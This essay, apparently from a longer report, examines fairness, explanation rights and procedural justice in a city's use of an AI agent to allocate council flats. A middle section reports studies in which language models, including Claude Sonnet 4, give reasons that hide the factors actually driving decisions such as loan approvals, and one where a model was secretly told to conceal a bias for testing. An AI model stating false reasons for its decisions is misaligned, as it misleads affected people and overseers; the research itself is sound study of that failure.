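Even a perfectly consistent agent may seem unfair. In *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*, Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) reported four laboratory experiments and a large one inside an organisation, in which people judged decisions about employees. They thought a decision was less fair if an algorithm had made it than if a person had made the same one. This was because they assumed that the algorithm was reductionist, meaning that it reduced an employee to numbers and left out qualities and circumstances that numbers can't capture.

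Later work partly supports this. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, people rated the AI judge lower partly because they expected it to be less thorough. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) cites surveys in which 70 per cent of the public supported AI in a supporting role in court but only 2 per cent had high trust in it for key decisions. It argues that some judicial tasks need much more consistency than others. The surveys don't show that reductionism causes this low trust, since people could equally be worried about mistakes.

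The algorithms that people had in mind in 2020 mostly worked from numbers, whereas a language model can read a letter about a sick child. People may still expect the older kind. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, propose that people judge a system by their own, often mistaken, idea of how it works, though they haven't yet tested this. If they are right, applicants who imagine that the agent just adds up points will think it ignored their letters even when it read them closely.

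But sometimes the complaint is correct. Suppose two mothers, Ruth and Leila, have equal claims to the last flat under the council's criteria. Each lives in one room with two children, and their incomes are the same. The agent gives the flat to Leila because she applied a week earlier. Ruth's letter explains that she looks after her father, who has dementia and lives across the road from the flat. The agent gave this no weight because the criteria don't mention caring for relatives. It treated the two women alike, but Ruth can fairly say that it ignored the most important fact in her case.

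If the agent had made an exception for Ruth, Leila would have had reason to complain. Leila might also look after a parent and not have mentioned it because the form didn't ask. Tyler describes a similar conflict in criminal sentencing, where magistrates can fit a sentence to the offender only if they are free to give different sentences for the same crime.

The city can take Ruth's father into account and still be consistent, as long as a reason that counts for Ruth counts for everyone. The council could decide that caring for a relative matters, ask all 1,000 applicants about it, and have the agent rank every file again overnight. The old officials would have needed weeks for this, so they would probably have either made a quiet exception for Ruth or refused to make one.

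But the form can't ask about everything, and next year another applicant will have a reason that nobody foresaw. The council could hold back a few flats for such cases and let officials allocate them. The officials would give written reasons, which would become part of the criteria the following year. They could consider a case like Ruth's in full. They would also have the chance to do favours again, so the city would need to check their reasons as carefully as it tests the agent.

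## What must an explanation do?

Ruth lost the last flat to Leila because Leila had applied a week earlier. If the city told Ruth only this, she still might not know whether to apply again, whether the agent had read her file correctly or whether anyone had thought about her father. An explanation of why a decision came out as it did can serve at least four purposes, each of which needs different information.

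| Job | Kind of explanation | What the city could give Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a person what to change | The changes that would have led to a different decision | Advice on whether anything she can do would help next year |
| Letting a person find an error | The facts the agent used and the rule it applied to them | The rooms, children, income and application date on her file |
| Showing the public that the city uses its power properly | An account of the whole system, including who approved it | The published rules and test results |
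| Showing respect | Reasons that someone sincerely addresses to her | A reply to what she wrote about her father |

Ruth can check the application date on file against her receipt if the letter includes it, but she can't check anything if the city tells her only that she had "lower priority".

### Telling people what to change

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have led to a different decision. When a city allocates flats by need, many of these explanations are true but useless. Ruth, who was refused, would have got the flat if she'd had a third child or if her landlord had evicted her. Even good advice can't help everyone, because with 100 flats for 1,000 applicants, 900 would still go without if every refused applicant followed it perfectly.

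Advice is more useful when everyone who meets the rules gets the benefit, but it can still go wrong. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, asked 20 language models to explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including the US federal rules on admission to public housing. One family had assets above the limit and owned a home it could live in, and either fact alone disqualified it. Gemma 4 12B, a small model, explained that the family's assets were too high. This was true, but if the family got its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

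Arunkumar V examined the combinations of facts that these housing rules would reject. Of 2,292 combinations, 2,204 had at least two independent reasons for rejection, and resolving only one was never enough to avoid it. These combinations are hypothetical, so they don't show how often real applicants are rejected for more than one reason.

Across all seven sets of rules, when a refusal had several reasons, the five most capable models cited enough of them to make success possible 92 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 23 to 70 per cent for the smallest models. This measure overstates how much the explanations help, because the applicant may still have to work out which change to make. Arunkumar V tested the specific changes that 13 mostly small models suggested to applicants and found that they would have led to approval in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

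A city that checked only whether its letters were true would miss most of these failures. Arunkumar V had three AI judges rate the explanations. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave high marks to more than 80 per cent of explanations and barely distinguished those that would work from those that wouldn't. When asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed, the best judge rated a working explanation above a failing one about 97 per cent of the time. Telling the model to list every rule behind the refusal also helped considerably.

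Sometimes there is no useful advice to give. In 86 per cent of the housing refusals with several reasons, facts the applicant couldn't change were enough on their own for a refusal. Telling these applicants honestly in the letter that they could do nothing to change the outcome would at least save them the trouble of trying.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2021) that people have a right to explanations from decision-makers, whatever the law requires. On this account, a right has to protect an important and widespread interest, and do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing too great a burden. Here that interest is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules, plan around them and challenge mistakes. It matters most in institutions, such as a city's housing office, that people can't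 avoid and whose officials have much more power and knowledge than they do.

To plan, people need causal explanations of what generally leads to success under the rules. To challenge a decision or comment on a proposed rule, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. Suppose the council breaks ties by application date because earlier applicants have waited longer. Once Ruth knows this, she can argue that a week's wait matters much less than her father's dementia.

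Vredenburgh argues that people need an explanation and not just evidence of a mistake, even if the evidence would cost less to provide. Her example is Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. All the jobs used personality tests, and he got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence would not have known that they had grounds to complain.

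An explanation can be useful without tracing every step of the computation. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, the government looked for benefit overpayments by assuming that people earned their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no work and were entitled to benefits. Once people knew the general method, they could challenge their debts without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

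Many people would need help to use even a simple explanation. Vredenburgh therefore argues that the right to an explanation should include free help from experts, who can also collect information from many cases. If the agent misreads handwritten doctors' letters from six families, a housing adviser who meets all six will see a pattern that no single family could.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that explanations of this kind are usually unnecessary, impossible to get or not the best way to achieve what people want from them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. In the housing example, at most 10 of the 900 refusals would be such cases. But an audit can show that about 10 refusals are wrong without showing which ones, and an applicant may be the only person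 who knows that the agent has recorded four rooms instead of one. Listing the recorded facts in each letter costs the city very little, so this part of the right is easy to defend. A detailed account of the agent's reasoning would need a stronger justification.

### What must the public be able to find out?

An explanation for Ruth wouldn't tell other residents whether the city treats applicants properly. Lazar argues that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community, because it is the community that authorises their power. Applied to the housing agent, the argument has four steps:

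1. Unless something extremely important is at stake, the city may use its power over applicants only if it follows proper procedures and has authority to use that power.
2. It meets these conditions only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it does.
3. They can determine this only if the city can explain how decisions are made and who makes them.
4. So if the city can't explain its use of the agent, its power is not fully legitimate, even if every flat goes to the right family.

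Lazar calls the second step the publicity requirement and gives several reasons for it. People can't hold officials to standards if they can't tell whether the officials are meeting them. Equality also depends partly on how people understand their relations with one another, so Lazar thinks people who can't tell whether the city treats them as equals don't have an equal relationship with it. Authorisation resembles consent, which counts for little if people don't know what they are consenting to.

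Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record of who was picked. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The constable's appointment is genuine, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable authority over you.

The example makes a good case for being able to check who holds power, but it's less clear that a procedure must be checkable to be fair. If a fire destroyed the city's records the day after a fair allocation, the allocation would still have been fair. Lazar could reply that residents were able to check it at the time. If residents could never check, they would have no more reason to trust a fair city than a corrupt one. The city should therefore let them check, even if publicity is only evidence of legitimacy and not part of it.

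Under the publicity requirement, the city must be able to explain any decision on request, and an explanation of the whole system may be enough. Residents need to know which rules the agent applies, whether anyone changed those rules to suit the software, what evidence the agent uses, and whether a trivial change to a file would change the result. They should also be able to trace each decision to the people responsible and to the source of their authority. If publishing some detail would help applicants cheat, the city can show it to the residents' representatives instead.

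Some people think accuracy matters more than explanation, because most patients would choose a treatment that works over a less effective one that doctors understand better. Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages that many uses of AI lack: trials can show whether a treatment works, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. The housing agent has only some of these advantages. The city can measure its mistakes by rechecking files, but a city that pays hotel bills for some homeless families has a financial interest in which applicants get flats.

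### Aren't people just as opaque?

People don't always know why they made a decision, and they often invent reasons afterwards. An official who gave a flat to a friend wouldn't mention the friendship in the refusal letters. If explanations were necessary for legitimacy, the old housing office might not have been legitimate either.

Lazar replies that institutions can explain decisions without revealing what anyone was thinking. A housing office can show what evidence an official had, which rules applied and whether similar families got similar treatment. Vredenburgh accepts that bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms and applies the right to explanation to both.

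These are good replies, but they also lower the standard for AI agents. If the city doesn't need to know an official's private motives, it doesn't need to understand every calculation inside the agent either. An agent is much easier to test than an official, though, so it seems fair to expect the city to test it more.

### Reasons as a sign of respect

*Beyond 'Voice'* (Bies, 1987), one of the early studies of explanation, surveyed 102 employed people. They tended to think a procedure was fairer if they'd had a chance to speak, if the decision-maker had justified the decision, and if the decision-maker seemed sincere. The survey can't establish causation, since people who already thought the procedure was fair may have been more willing to believe the decision-maker was sincere. Still, it suggests that people treat an explanation as more than information.

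It's hard to see how an agent could be sincere. An official who writes to Ruth that she is sorry the rules took no account of Ruth's father may mean it. An agent can write the same to 900 people in minutes, and its words aren't evidence that anyone at the city knows Ruth has a father. If officials spent 10 minutes replying to each of the 900 refused applicants, it would take 150 hours, or about 20 working days. A city without enough staff time for this could have officials reply only to applicants who raise something the rules don't cover. It should tell the others that software wrote their letter. Some people may be content with an empty explanation, so their satisfaction wouldn't prove that the city had treated them with respect.

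People want to understand AI systems, but they will give up some understanding for accuracy. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants thought it more important to be able to understand an AI system when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but in those same conditions they put accuracy first if they couldn't have both. Flats are scarce and the stakes are high, so many residents might prefer an opaque agent that makes 10 mistakes to a clearer one that makes 20.

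That study predates the widespread use of chatbots. The usual choice then was between a simple model people could follow and a more accurate one they couldn't. Language models can now produce a fluent explanation of almost any decision, but the explanation may be false.

### When the stated reasons aren't the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the factors behind a decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure. An incomplete explanation leaves out factors that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites factors that didn't.

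Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out factors that influenced the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model decided. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave answers based on stereotypes and justified them without mentioning the stereotypes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which researchers put hints to the answer into questions, and reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hints less than 20 per cent of the time.

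*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for hidden factors in decisions much closer to the housing case. Seven models decided whom to interview, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. Another AI model read a few applications and suggested factors that might influence the decisions. The researchers then made two versions of each application that differed in one factor. They checked whether the decision changed and whether the model making it gave that factor as a reason. They counted a factor as hidden if it had a statistically significant effect and the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

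Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the first and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second. Across 2,500 such pairs, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. Two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones, again usually without citing the writing style as a reason.

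Most of these effects were small, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the hidden factors might be legitimate ones that the model didn't mention. But the method seems fairly reliable. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide the bias, they detected it in 34 of 40 tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models are more faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. But Arcuschin and colleagues found as many hidden biases in one reasoning model as in a related model without that training. The results may differ because the tests did, since it may be easier for a model to acknowledge an obvious hint than a slight preference for formal prose.

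Suppose the housing agent had preferred Leila because her letter was more formal, but told Ruth that the application date had decided it. Ruth would apply earlier next year, though rewriting her letter might have helped her more. She would check the date, find it correct and give up on an appeal. A councillor who read all 900 refusals would find a proper reason in each and no sign of the preference for formal writing. Even if the agent had been polite, the city would have misled Ruth about how it had treated her.

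Leila did apply first, so the decision would still be correct under the council's rules. The letter would justify the decision without explaining it. Lazar thinks justification alone isn't enough, because the public also needs to know how the city reached its decision. Explanation also matters for a practical reason, because an agent that favors formal letters was right this time only by luck and will be wrong when the formal letter comes from the family that applied second.

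### Could tests replace stated reasons?

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Taylor suggests judging opaque systems by their outcomes instead, but admits it's unclear how well this would protect fairness or people's control over their lives. How far testing outcomes can replace giving reasons depends on what the explanation needs to do.

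For the public, tests are better than stated reasons. The city could run thousands of files in pairs, with one letter in formal prose and the other in plain prose, and publish the difference in outcomes. No one could discover a four-point preference by reading refusal letters. But tests find only the factors that someone thinks to test, and it's hard to change one factor without changing others. Arcuschin and colleagues had to discard 42 per cent of their candidate factors because a quality check found that the changes also altered something else.

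A test can also show that a factor matters without showing why. In Taylor's example, a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The bank might use loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth. Rerunning the decision would give the same result in either case, but the second reason is much harder to defend. To find out which reason applies, the public would have to ask the people who designed or chose the system.

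A record of the facts would be more useful to Ruth than the agent's reasoning. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) checks whether hiring models' stated assessments match the résumé, but notes that this check doesn't establish whether the assessments reflect the model's internal computation. If the agent has recorded the wrong number of children, Ruth can prove it without knowing anything about the agent's internal computation. The city should keep her file, the agent's instructions and the exact version of the model, because rerunning her case on a newer version would test a different agent.

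The city can also use reruns to test the agent's advice before sending it. If the advice says that a more recent doctor's letter would help a family, the city can add a made-up letter to a copy of the file and see whether the ranking changes. The test couldn't guarantee a flat next year, when the other applicants will be different, but it would catch advice that would have made no difference this year.

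The city could avoid much of the problem if the agent only copied the facts from each file onto a form and an ordinary program ranked the families by the council's rules. The explanation of the ranking could then come directly from the program, as Arunkumar V recommends for eligibility decisions, so it would be exact. A language model used to put that explanation into plain English would need to be given the rules. One model Arunkumar V tested gave housing applicants a usable explanation every time when it had the rules, but only 15 per cent of the time without them.

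Only the agent's reading of the file would remain opaque, and applicants could check the completed form because they know how many rooms they live in. But the form would have no box for Ruth's father, so someone at the city would still have to read and answer her letter.

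## How much does procedure count for, compared with results?

Hearing applicants and answering their letters takes staff time that a city could use to recheck files. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on whether people care more about how the city decides or what it decides. Tyler thinks they care mainly about how it decides. He said on Common Law, a podcast from the University of Virginia's law school, that authorities who want people to accept them should focus on creating procedures that people will experience as fair. In his Chicago survey, Tyler found that people's view of the procedure strongly influenced how satisfied they were with the result and what they thought of the police and courts.

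Surveys are weak evidence of how much procedure counts compared with results, because the same people rate the procedure and the result, and someone who lost may think worse of both. Experiments can do better by varying the procedure and the result separately.

"Result" can also mean either how far a decision matches what a person wanted, which psychologists call outcome favourability, or how often the agent makes mistakes. Ruth, who lost the last flat to Leila, got a bad result in the first sense even if the agent was right. The city can reduce mistakes, but with 100 flats it can't give more than 100 of the 1,000 applicants what they want.

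### Does a fair procedure win over the losers?

The main challenge to Tyler comes from Sweden. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 500 journal articles on procedural fairness. Only 52 reported experiments that changed the actual procedure, and only three of those specifically examined whether people accepted the decision.

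So they ran 27 experiments of their own. In 18 of them, people read about an issue such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, said which side they were on, and then learned who had made the decision and what it was. In the other nine, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, and either donated it to Doctors Without Borders or kept it for a party. Some experiments compared a direct vote with a decision by experts or representatives. Others varied how a vote or an expert decision worked, for example whether students could discuss the options first. Afterwards, participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision.

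In the first experiment, 312 adults read that either a local referendum or expert officials had decided on the ban. Getting the decision they wanted raised people's acceptance by 0.397 on a scale from 0 to 1, while having a referendum rather than a decision by officials raised it by 0.097.

Esaiasson and colleagues use a causal model to split these totals into direct effects and effects through perceived fairness. The referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with 0.378 more acceptance. This gives an indirect effect of 0.108 (0.285 × 0.378), and a direct effect of −0.011 brings the total to 0.097. Getting the preferred decision raised acceptance directly by 0.323. It also raised perceived fairness by 0.196, which adds 0.074 (0.196 × 0.378), for a total of 0.397.

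This helps explain why surveys find such a close link between fairness and acceptance. People who think a process was fair are more willing to accept the decision, but some of them think it was fair because they won. The researchers didn't randomly assign how fair people thought the process was, so the 0.378 could partly reflect the effect of acceptance on perceived fairness. This doesn't affect the two totals, because they come from comparing people who got different procedures and different results.

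Esaiasson and colleagues describe the effect of the outcome as about twice that of the procedure, but the gap was much wider in most of their experiments. A simple average across all 27 gives 0.33 for the outcome and 0.04 for the procedure. The outcome had a statistically significant effect in every experiment, and the procedure in only seven. They then repeated the test with a random sample of 1,001 Swedish adults and a live political issue, whether a town should ban begging. The outcome changed acceptance by 0.416. Holding a referendum instead of leaving the decision to councillors changed it by 0.024, which could be chance.

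Two of the school experiments are closer to the housing agent. In the first, experts decided what to do with the money, and only some classes could discuss it beforehand. Discussion raised perceived fairness by 0.166 but acceptance by only 0.015. Similarly, the AI interviews made people feel heard without clearly making them more willing to comply. In the second, the experimenters made some classes vote again in favour of the side that had lost. Leaving the vote alone raised acceptance by 0.135, more than half the effect of getting the preferred result. People may care much more about a procedure when they can see somebody rigging it.

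These experiments concern policy decisions, which affect many people at once. A refusal letter is an individual decision, like the rejection of a building permit, and Esaiasson and colleagues warn against generalising from one kind to the other. The results therefore apply better to the council's decision to use an agent than to the agent's decision to turn Ruth down.

They conclude that a government can do little to make people accept a difficult decision by improving its procedures. For the city, though, even a small effect might be worthwhile, because a better procedure reaches all 1,000 applicants. If it raised each person's acceptance by 0.04, the total gain would be 40. If getting a flat raised a person's acceptance by 0.33, the city would need about 120 more flats to achieve the same gain. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these effects for housing, but it shows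 that the outcome can affect each person more than the procedure does and still be harder for the city to change.

### After a refusal

*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed research on layoffs, court cases, pay and other decisions, and found the same pattern in 45 independent samples. A fair procedure made more difference to people with bad outcomes than to people with good ones, and the outcome made more difference to people who thought the procedure was unfair.

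In one of the studies, which measured theft, Jerald Greenberg had 102 students do clerical work and underpaid some of them. He also varied whether there was a sound basis for the pay and how considerately the experimenter behaved. Students who were both underpaid and treated unfairly took the most money they weren't owed.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld discuss several explanations, which all assume that people try to make sense of bad or unexpected events. A family that doesn't get a flat will want to know how the agent chose, while one that does has little reason to ask. The family that missed out will feel more resentful if it can easily imagine a better result and sees no good justification for the one it got. Self-interest could also play a part, because people can put up with one bad result if they expect to do better later, and a fair procedure gives them some reason to expect that. This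 would matter to an applicant who plans to reapply next year.

Some studies found no such interaction, and a few found the opposite, especially when they measured how people felt about themselves. The reversal appeared, for example, in the self-esteem of students who had just received their exam results. This may be because students who do badly on a fair exam can't blame anyone else.

The review also doesn't establish how large the effect is. Brockner and Wiesenfeld didn't combine the results statistically because the studies measured such different reactions, from theft to commitment to a trade union. Many of the studies also relied on people's ratings of the procedure, and the Swedish experiments suggest that such ratings depend partly on the outcome.

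Esaiasson and colleagues tested for this interaction in their own data and found no evidence of it. One possible reason is that losing a vote about religious symbols is much less personal than losing a job. If so, the city's treatment of applicants will probably matter more to the 900 than the Swedish averages suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

### What happened when the police tried it

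Police forces have tested Tyler's ideas in real encounters, which avoids the problem of asking people to imagine a decision, but the results of the three best-known trials conflict.

The first experiment took place at roadblocks in Queensland, Australia, where police stop drivers at random for breath tests. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned officers at half of 60 roadblocks to carry out the usual test and those at the other half to follow a longer script, which is described in CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of evaluated programmes. Officers using the script told drivers that the stop was random, explained why drink-driving worried them, asked for suggestions and thanked drivers for their time.

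Drivers who heard the script were 0.18 standard deviations more satisfied with the police, just below the conventional threshold for a small effect. They also reported complying slightly more, by 0.07 standard deviations. About 17 per cent said the stop had changed how they thought about the police, compared with 12.5 per cent of the other drivers, but CrimeSolutions points out that the survey didn't ask whether their views had changed for better or worse. Only 13 per cent of the drivers returned the survey.

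Scottish police tried something similar over Christmas 2013, giving officers in half of the country's 20 road policing units a checklist of points to cover and a leaflet to hand out. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) found that this seemed to lower drivers' ratings of their encounters. Compared with the other units, fairness ratings fell by 0.19 and satisfaction by 0.21, mostly because ratings improved for the other units but not for these. Both results were significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than usual, and fewer than 7 per cent of drivers returned the questionnaire. The checklist had no clear effect on general trust in the police or on their perceived legitimacy.

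The results may have differed between the two countries because officers already treated drivers differently. The standard Queensland test took less than 20 seconds and involved little conversation. Scottish officers already explained themselves and chatted with drivers, and over 80 per cent of drivers gave positive answers about the encounter. MacQueen and Bradford suggest that the checklist might have made friendly officers sound bureaucratic or held drivers up for too long, but they had no data to test either idea.

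If that is right, a courteous letter from the housing agent could be an improvement where the office used to send one line, but it might seem worse where officials used to telephone applicants and talk the refusal through.

The third trial, *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022), tested much more than a script. Of 28 officers in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, half had 40 hours of training in giving people a voice, acting neutrally, showing respect and demonstrating good motives. The officers then patrolled 120 high-crime streets, divided randomly between the two groups. Observers rode along without knowing which officers had been trained.

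The trained officers listened more and were less often disrespectful. They made over 60 per cent fewer arrests, and their streets had 14 per cent fewer recorded crimes than the other streets during the trial, though the number of calls from the public reporting crime did not clearly differ. Compared with residents of the other streets, residents of these streets became less likely to think the police harassed people or used too much force, but they rated police fairness and legitimacy about the same.

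One possible reason is that the trained officers did only about half to three-fifths of the policing on their streets, so residents still met many officers without the training. Many residents may also never have met a trained officer. Similarly, an applicant's view of the city will depend on much more than one letter from the housing agent.

*Procedural justice and forensic mental health* summarises a systematic review that pooled 28 studies of police training of this kind. The odds ratio for compliance and cooperation was 1.62, which means that if half of people would otherwise have cooperated, about 62 per cent did so after the training. The odds ratio was 1.75 for satisfaction and confidence and 1.58 for legitimacy. The legitimacy figure is nearly as large as the one for compliance, but too uncertain to rule out chance. The evidence that fair treatment makes people more cooperative is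 therefore better than the evidence that it increases perceived legitimacy, but this does not show that it has no effect on legitimacy.

### What would people choose for themselves?

Until recently, few studies of AI varied the procedure and the error rate together while asking the people the system would judge. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) varied both the governance and the outcomes of companies' algorithmic decisions and asked how legitimate the decisions seemed. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin did much the same for public policy.

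Wang and colleagues describe several other studies that left the question open. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found that people facing a loan decision valued explanations and a way to contest the decision, while adding a human supervisor didn't affect how fair it seemed. But the algorithm's performance was the same throughout. Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. Bansak and Paulson (2024) varied performance and found that people often preferred human decision-makers to algorithms, depending on the context and on how well each performed, but their participants were judging decisions that affected other people.

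Wang and colleagues ran an experiment in which American job seekers chose between pairs of hiring systems. Six features of the systems varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one, including the option to appeal, changed the chance that people would choose a system.

| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that job seekers choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
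| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent | 28.5 |
| AI screens applicants and a person decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A rejected applicant can have a person review the case | 15.6 |
| An applicant can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

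Job seekers therefore valued having a person decide about as much as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. They valued an appeal more than twice as much as a bias audit. Wang and colleagues think this may be because an applicant can use an appeal, whereas an audit only checks the system as a whole.

Following these preferences could lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose the housing agent wrongly refuses 10 of the 100 families with the strongest claims when it decides alone. If officials treat its list as a suggestion, they overrule some of its correct decisions and the number rises to 20. Going by the job seekers' choices, the officials' involvement would be worth about 29 points and the agent's greater accuracy about 14, so people would on average choose the officials, even though 10 more of these families would be wrongly refused. If the city let the agent decide but offered an appeal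 to a person, the agent's option would gain nearly 16 points and the two would be about equally popular.

The sum is rough because the effects may not add up, and Wang and colleagues warn that their estimates don't measure how much of one feature people would give up to get another. Job seekers can also apply elsewhere, but many people who need a council flat can't. Still, the sum suggests that a city could keep the more accurate system without losing much support, as long as it offered a real way to challenge the result.

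### Is procedure only a way to correct mistakes?

Job seekers valued an appeal about equally however often the system made mistakes, which is hard to explain if they wanted one only to correct mistakes. An experiment that is too small or too noisy can miss a real change, so Wang and colleagues decided before looking at the data to treat a change of up to five percentage points as negligible. The whole range of plausible changes (the 90 per cent confidence interval) fell within that limit for the appeal, the human option from the start, the audit and the explanation. The appeal and the human option would also have passed with a limit of three points.

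Human involvement didn't pass the test, but its value fell when the system made the most mistakes, whereas the error-correction theory predicts a rise. It was worth 28.5 points when the system made the fewest mistakes, 28.9 in the middle and 23.9 when it made the most. The drop to 23.9 may not be real, since it was no longer clear when the researchers used a different statistical model.

Another comparison counts against the theory. When the AI only makes suggestions, a person can see the applications it would have rejected, but nobody reviews those applications when the AI screens applicants first. Someone worried about wrongful rejections should therefore prefer suggestions more strongly as mistakes become more common. Job seekers preferred suggestions by three points, but the preference was no stronger when the system made more mistakes.

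These results fit the idea that people value an appeal partly as a sign of respect, but they also fit other explanations. Job seekers may have thought that a company whose software makes many mistakes would run a poor appeals process too, so their lower trust in the appeal offset their greater need for it. Some may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate implied. The features also required nothing of the job seekers, whereas a real appeal takes time and effort and may fail.

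The experiment also can't show whether people would want an appeal against an agent that never made mistakes, because every system in it made some.

### Before the decision and after it

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. In the first Swedish experiment, the procedure had a larger effect than the outcome on how fair people thought the process was (0.285 compared with 0.196), but the outcome had four times as large an effect as the procedure on acceptance. A researcher who had asked the same 312 people only about fairness could have concluded that Tyler was right.

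How much procedure counts also depends on whether people are judging a decision or the institution that made it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld cite earlier research in which the fairness of the outcome mattered more to people's satisfaction with the result, while the fairness of the procedure mattered more to their opinion of the institution. Esaiasson and colleagues allow that fair procedures may build trust over many years, even if they do little to reconcile people to one unwelcome decision. A city that allocates flats every year has reason to care about that trust, but a survey taken the week after the letters go out would probably not detect it.

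People may apply through a process even if they doubt its legitimacy. In the American experiment, job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of five on average, and their willingness to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8 per cent doubted that it was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. People who need a job or a flat can't always avoid a process they object to. The city can therefore learn very little from the number of applications about whether people think it has the right to use an agent.

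The Swedish and American experiments probably differ most in timing. The Swedes knew the decision when they said whether they accepted it. The job seekers chose a system before knowing whether it would accept or reject them, so they couldn't favour a procedure just because it had given them what they wanted. They had to think about how they would like an employer to treat them either way.

To find out whether residents think hearings and appeals are worth the money, the city should therefore ask them before it allocates the flats. Even then, not everyone will be impartial, because applicants with weaker claims stand to gain from mistakes.

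## Can people be led to accept an illegitimate decision?

Even if the city asks residents before it allocates the flats, they can judge the process only by what they know of it, and most of that comes from the city. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, gives an example of a decision-maker using this advantage. The lawyers in an American damages claim had agreed a settlement without their clients in the room, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that the plaintiff might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. So the judge, wearing his robe, took her to an unused courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness stand. She then accepted the settlement.

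The settlement may have been a good one, but the lawyers had already fixed its terms, and she might well have accepted a bad one after the same performance. Her acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the terms were fair, though it does show how much she wanted to be heard.

### A cheap way to win consent

Ronald Cohen raised this worry in 1985 about companies that let employees take part in decisions. Employers and employees have conflicting interests, so an employer might offer a limited say as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". The sociologist Erving Goffman had described a similar tactic among con artists, who "cool the mark out" by helping a victim accept the loss and go home quietly. Goffman thought shops' complaints departments did much the same. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal,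 so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

A hearing that seems fair can affect what people do as well as what they say in surveys. In a study of federal courts in nine American states, people could accept an arbitrator's award or insist on a trial. Their choice was more strongly associated with how fair they thought the procedure was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). Some people may therefore accept a poor award because they thought the hearing was fair.

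Critics call this false consciousness, a Marxist term for the way institutions keep workers ignorant of how capitalism treats them. Many scholars are uneasy about the term because academics can use it to tell ordinary people that they misunderstand their own lives. MacCoun suggests avoiding this by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it actually does, which doesn't require a view about which outcomes are just.

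*Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that having a voice makes people think they will get what they want. The city could check for this by asking applicants, both those the agent has interviewed and those it hasn't, to estimate their chances of getting a flat. With 100 flats for 1,000 applicants, the average answer should be about 10 per cent. If interviewed applicants say 30 per cent on average and the others say 12, the interviews have misled people, whatever anyone thinks of the city's housing policy.

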